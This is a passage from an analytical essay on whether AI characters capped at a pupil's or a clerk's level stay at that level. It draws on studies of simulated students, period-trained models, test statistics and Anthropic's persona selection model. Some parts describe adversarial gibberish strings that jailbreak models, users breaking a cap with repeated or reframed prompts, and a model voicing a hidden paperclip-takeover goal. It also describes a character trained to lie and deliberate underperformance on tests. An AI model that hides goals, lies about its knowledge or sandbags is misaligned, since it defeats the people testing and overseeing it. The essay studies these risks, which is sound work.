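Some of the evidence about simulated pupils comes from the working that models write out. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives a model a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and tells it to reach that answer as a confident seventh-grader making one plausible mistake. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the correct answer, 10, then added a step to turn it into the pupil's answer, 4. Written steps can misdescribe a computation, as Claude's account of carrying did. But when a model writes the right answer before the wrong one, we at least know that it can produce both.

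A model playing someone who knows less can also reveal its own ability in conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children, all of which contained at least one departure from the child's assigned knowledge. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures consisted of knowledge or methods the child wasn't supposed to have. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort made such lapses slightly more common in multi-turn conversations.

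### Models that never learned the later facts

A modern model playing Darwin can be contrasted with a model trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text written no later than 1913. Its developers measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff, whereas Llama 3.1 8B assigned about the same probability to descriptions of events from every period.

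Varnum et al. (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, make the same distinction for Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930. They warn that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Talkie's ignorance of later facts is built in, since no change of role can recover a fact the network never learned. But a user could still explain such a fact to it, and the cutoff doesn't set any particular limit on how well it reasons.

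These two kinds of model may be hard to tell apart by what they write. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.8 for fidelity to the date, and the conversational version of Talkie scored 87.7. Talkie scored higher on human authenticity, 32.1 to 24.0. A convincing period voice is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks modern knowledge.

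### How the three standards treat these characters

A behaviourist would treat the probe results as evidence about what a character would do in untested situations. The fine-tuned Darwin gives the right name and talks like a Victorian, but abandons most of Darwin's false beliefs when first challenged. A short interview might not have revealed this difference in behaviour. Maia-2's beginner plays at a beginner's level in the positions that Jiao and colleagues chose, as long as nobody changes the rating or the network.

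The mechanistic standard counts more heavily against the fine-tuned Darwin. The historical Darwin knew no modern physics that contradicted the aether theory, whereas Llama still represents the theory as much less true than the facts Darwin got right. The chess result is harder to judge. Human beginners may also notice that a piece is under attack and then forget to move it, so finding the threat in Maia-2's activations doesn't by itself show that its blunder differs from theirs. It would be more surprising if beginners registered all 172 features as reliably as experts do.

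Functionalists would ask what a supposed belief does. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a suitable test, which is that a simulated pupil's misconception should guide the pupil's reasoning and change only in response to feedback that addresses that reasoning. Telling Darwin that many experts disagree gives him no reason to doubt the aether, so a Darwin who really believed in it should usually keep the belief. The version trained on in-character answers mostly fails this test. Open Character Training produced a Darwin whose false beliefs survived the challenge more often than not and usually carried over into later answers, so they function much more like beliefs. A functionalist could accept them as beliefs even if the network also retains the evidence against them, since people sometimes fail to apply what they know. But someone relying on this Darwin to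 remain ignorant of modern physics would still need to know whether a user could get the model to use that evidence.

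## Whether a character capped at human level is as safe as a person

A simulated Darwin who lets slip some modern physics endangers nobody. A character's limits matter more when someone offers them as a reason to trust it. The argument for trusting a human-level character has three premises:

1. The character is modelled on people, because the predictor learned to write it from human text.
2. A character modelled on people performs at a human level.
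3. Something that performs at a human level is as dangerous as a person of that level, and laws and institutions can handle such people.

If all three hold, a character at the level of a competent adult is no more dangerous than a competent adult, and a character capped at a child's level is presumably safer still. Conjecture wanted similar assurance from systems that compute as humans do. This argument requires much less, because it depends on where the character came from and not on how the network computes its words.

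### In what sense the character is modelled on people

The first premise is largely true of the training text, but the predictor may not have learned everything about the people who wrote it. The behavioural standard requires the character to talk and decide as people do, which we can check only in the situations we try. The mechanistic standard requires the network to compute as people do, and learning from their writing doesn't ensure that, as Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 shows. A functionalist would want the character's beliefs and motives to have the same effects as a person's. The simulated Darwin gave up most of his false beliefs when first challenged, which suggests that some ways of making characters don't achieve this.

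Writing is also a poor record of what one person can do. A published proof may have taken several people years, and the authors and referees have removed most of the mistakes before it appears. A network that learns to continue such documents learns to match the finished product. Even a network that imitates human text faithfully could therefore outperform the individuals who wrote it, especially if it produces in a minute what took them a year.

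### Why a superhuman answer would be a prediction error

The second premise can be defended even if, as Yudkowsky argues, a predictor may become more capable than the people it predicts. A better predictor of ten-year-olds uses its extra ability to reproduce their mistakes more exactly. Training would penalise it for writing a brilliant answer where a child would have written a poor one, because that would be a prediction error.

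The size of the penalty is easy to work out. Let ε be the total probability that the predictor gives to answers no person would write. It then has only 1 − ε to divide among the answers people do write. Even if it divides this perfectly, its average loss is higher than necessary by

−log₂(1 − ε)

bits per answer. If ε is 10%, that is 0.15 bits, and the predictor can avoid the penalty only by reducing ε to zero. On this argument, a growing gap in ability between the predictor and the character isn't dangerous in itself, because the extra ability makes the character more lifelike.

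However, the penalty is tiny when superhuman answers are rare. If ε is 0.1%, the penalty is 0.0014 bits, and training may never correct such a small error while larger ones remain. The penalty also applies only to text like the network's training data, but a user can type a prompt unlike any existing document.

At best, this argument supports only a behavioural version of the premise, because it describes a very capable predictor in which only the outputs are limited to human level. By the mechanistic standard, that limit wouldn't be enough to make the character's cognitive level human. A functionalist would object that the rest of the network's ability can still affect the text if the conversation changes.

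### Training that rewards results

The developers of the leading models no longer train them only by imitation. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program might check whether an answer is correct or whether some code works. Training then makes successful outputs more likely, whether or not a person could have produced them. In the story about the boy who forgets to shift the second row, 3,470 was the better prediction, but a program that checks the arithmetic would reward only the correct answer, 9,716.

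A common form of this training also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If training worked perfectly, the new probability q of an answer y would satisfy

q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is the original probability, r(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose an answer beyond any human had a probability of 0.1% after imitation, and that it earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. With β at 0.1, its probability rises to about 96%. Real training only approximates this, and it can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. But it can make a superhuman answer common when imitation had only made it rare.

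Reinforcement learning can even work without human examples. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started with random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games.

The Assistant has exceeded people in some fields. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the announcement, which says that Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude".

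The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted it. A proof checker is a good example of a test that rewards results, because it accepts any valid proof, however strange it might look to a mathematician.

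The certification covers the proof and doesn't divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. But Harrison Dupré reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Someone writing ten pages every day would need 68 years to produce that many. According to Anthropic, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but found a new result as a by-product. The later proof soon showed that this failure wasn't the limit of Claude's ability.

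METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are still improving fast and are becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would probably take people far longer than the original ones.

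The human times behind these measurements are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then mean about 4 to 23 hours. This uncertainty makes it hard to say exactly where human level lies, which anyone setting a cap would need to know.

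Other results show how uneven the Assistant's abilities are. In a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve each of 100 working programs and beat the experts' solutions on 86, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

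We would expect this unevenness if rewards for results, rather than imitation, had taken the models past people. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Progress had not detectably sped up on another measure, which tests models without external tools, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that setting. But there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

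Future models may also train on a lot of text written by AI systems, including Claude's proof, which is public. If a document begins as a proof by Claude, an answer at an ordinary human level may then be the wrong prediction.

So the second premise is false of the Assistant in at least some fields, even by the behavioural standard. Only characters that a designer deliberately limits might satisfy it.

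### What a thousand clean tests can establish

The models that took the Norwegian reading test still got nearly everything right when told to act like a fifth-grader. Better ways of limiting a model may work, but they have to limit a predictor that keeps improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures from OpenAI for 13 models before post-training. On a fixed set of text from the company's own code, the average prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures show that the predictor behind a limited character can improve a great deal while the character's level stays the same, though they don't show that the models got better at predicting children.

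Suppose a designer has found a promising limit, and an examiner tests it with 1,000 independent trials. Each trial gives the character a task that nobody at the stated level could do, and the character fails every time. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The examiner looks for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

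(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the character exceeds its level in less than about 0.3% of cases. For n clean trials, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

At a rate of 0.3%, the character would exceed its level 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't show that. If the rate were one in 10,000, the test would still find no cases about 90% of the time, and the character would exceed its level about 100 times in a million uses. The examiner would need about three million trials without a case to lower the bound to one in a million.

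These figures assume the trials are independent. Suppose the examiner wrote only 50 prompts and ran each 20 times. If each prompt either always or never gets past the limit, repeating it adds no information, so there are effectively only 50 trials. The bound is then 5.8%, nearly twenty times as high.

The examiner must also draw the trials from the same mixture of inputs that users will supply. Suppose that 1% of uses are of a kind nobody thought to test, such as a long conversation in a rare language. The character could exceed its level in all of them, which would raise the overall rate to as much as 1.3% even if the 0.3% bound holds for the rest. No number of further trials of the kinds already tested would reveal this. Such tests also assume that the system isn't underperforming on purpose, an assumption that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) supports for OpenAI's GPT-5.

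Someone who wants to break the limit won't choose inputs at random either. If ordinary prompts break it 0.3% of the time, even a user who just kept trying them would have a 50% chance of success within 231 attempts. A bank clerk would remember a swindler's failed attempt, but a user can usually start a new conversation with a character that remembers nothing.

To expect the limit to hold on untested inputs, a designer needs a reason based on how the system works. Talkie was trained on text from before 1930, which is a reason to expect that it doesn't know facts from later years. Similarly, a designer who wanted a character with little skill at mathematics could use a small network that wasn't good at mathematics under any prompt the designer tried. The examiner would still be inferring the limit from a finite number of tests, but the same network wouldn't already be solving hard problems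 as the Assistant.

### Speed and copies

If the cap holds perfectly, each character works as well as a competent clerk and never better. The third premise compares one such character with one clerk, but the owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies at once, each working faster than a person and without sleep.

Copies can solve problems that one of them usually can't. Take a problem that a clerk solves in one attempt out of 20. If 100 copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

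1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A group of copies will nearly always solve a problem that a single clerk fails to solve 95% of the time, as long as someone can easily recognise a correct answer. This happens even though each copy stays at its own level.

There are limits to this. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts may be far from independent. If a problem is completely beyond the clerk, more copies won't help. Many jobs also contain steps that have to happen in order. If N copies share the fraction f of a job that can be divided, they finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

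1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 90% of a job can be divided, 1,000 copies finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy. If each copy also works ten times as fast as a person, the steps that can't be divided speed up too, and the group finishes about 99 times as fast as one person.

Our institutions rely on people being slow and few in number. A swindler who can make 30 phone calls a day is a problem for the local police. Ten thousand copies of that swindler can make 300,000 calls a day, though none is cleverer than the original. The victims' banks could run copies of their own to detect the calls, so the outcome isn't certain, but it no longer depends on how dangerous one swindler is.

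Institutions also rely on people being different. Many companies require two employees to approve a large payment. If each has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent payment, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about one in 10,000. If two copies of one character read the same documents and always make the same mistakes, both will approve about one in 100, so requiring the second approval doesn't reduce the risk.

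None of the three standards solves this problem for the third premise. Under the behavioural standard, we can rate the group as a whole, as Burnell and colleagues would by testing the complete system, but its level may be well above the clerk's. The mechanistic and functionalist standards don't help, because even an exact emulation of a clerk's mind would gain the same power from speed and copying. A cap on each character therefore has to come with limits on how many copies can run, how fast they can work and what they can do together.

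*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. The assessment gives some evidence of what large amounts of AI labour can do, although nobody held that labour at a human level. METR estimated that the abilities of the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of having many AI workers from that of having very able ones.

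### What the persona selection model implies

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in February 2026, supports part of the safety argument. Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about which character the network has learned to write is the Assistant. If developers train a network to write code with hidden security flaws, the examples fit a malicious programmer better than a helpful one. In conversations unrelated to code, the network may then express a wish to harm people. If the prompts ask for insecure code, the same examples fit a helpful programmer, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear.

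On this account, a dangerous Assistant should be dangerous in ways that people recognise. Marks and colleagues expect the danger to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives, and they think this will make dangerous traits easier to look for inside a network. The third premise depends on roughly this, since institutions have long experience of ambitious and resentful people.

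But some characters are modelled on fictional machines, which are common in the human text the network learns from. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued it with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model took it from such writing.

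Familiar motives don't imply a human level of ability either. Marks and colleagues imagine superintelligent characters in explaining one version of their view, and their account suggests how post-training could select one. Suppose a network initially gives a 99.9% probability to the Assistant being a gifted human and 0.1% to its being an AI far beyond any human. Training then rewards a solution that the human would find once in 1,000 attempts and the AI once in two. This multiplies the odds of the superhuman character by 500, raising its probability from 0.1% to 33%. A second such example raises it above 99%. Real training is much messier, but rewarding superhuman work is evidence for a superhuman character.

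Assistants also make mistakes that a person with their other abilities wouldn't make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues mostly blame such mistakes on weaknesses in the network, as they do for the miscounted letters in "strawberry". They don't think the model has stopped writing a humanlike character. For the 3 + 5 answers, they suggest the model combined two conflicting expectations, that the Assistant says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable.

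If they are right, these mistakes are poor evidence that a character is at human level. A mistake caused by the network's weakness may be a built-in limit, but that limit lasts only until developers release a better network. The mistake is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks, since an assistant that compares decimals worse than a child can still prove theorems better than an expert.

Weaknesses in the network can also break a limit. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues think these strings corrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character behaves. Even a designer who fully understood a simulated pupil's personality could not predict which strings would make it solve an equation beyond its limit.

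How far we can trust a cap also depends on whether anything besides the character has aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without committing to any. At one end, the network is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, and plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, the network runs the character as a simulation, much as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own.

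| View of the network | What may have aims besides the character | What this means for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself | The network could drop the cap when this suits its aims |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, playing the capped one | The cap holds only while the actor stays in role |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects characters | Each character may keep its own level while the mechanism switches to an abler one |
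| Operating system | Nothing | No hidden aim threatens the cap, but a change in the text can end it |

An example from Marks and colleagues shows the difference between an actor and a router. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob isn't lying, because he doesn't know what happened. In both cases the limit is output-only, since the network can still simulate the Alice who knows the results.

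A simulated pupil could work in either way. Questioning the pupil about its honesty might expose a lying Alice, but it wouldn't help with Bob, who has nothing to hide. In Bob's case, the examiner would need to find out what makes the network switch characters.

The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since the model showed no sign of pursuing its own aims outside its usual role.

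Another experiment counts against the simplest operating-system view. A user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and the researchers had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the underlying network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability in such tests. So the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. The network may have adopted those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. If abilities carry over in the same way, that could partly explain why simulated fifth-graders read so well.

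Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could give a network more opportunity to develop aims outside its characters, although they hadn't noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025. Even if the operating-system view is right, a user could bring back the network's full ability by writing that the pupil's mathematics professor has just walked in, without any human or machine intending to break the cap.
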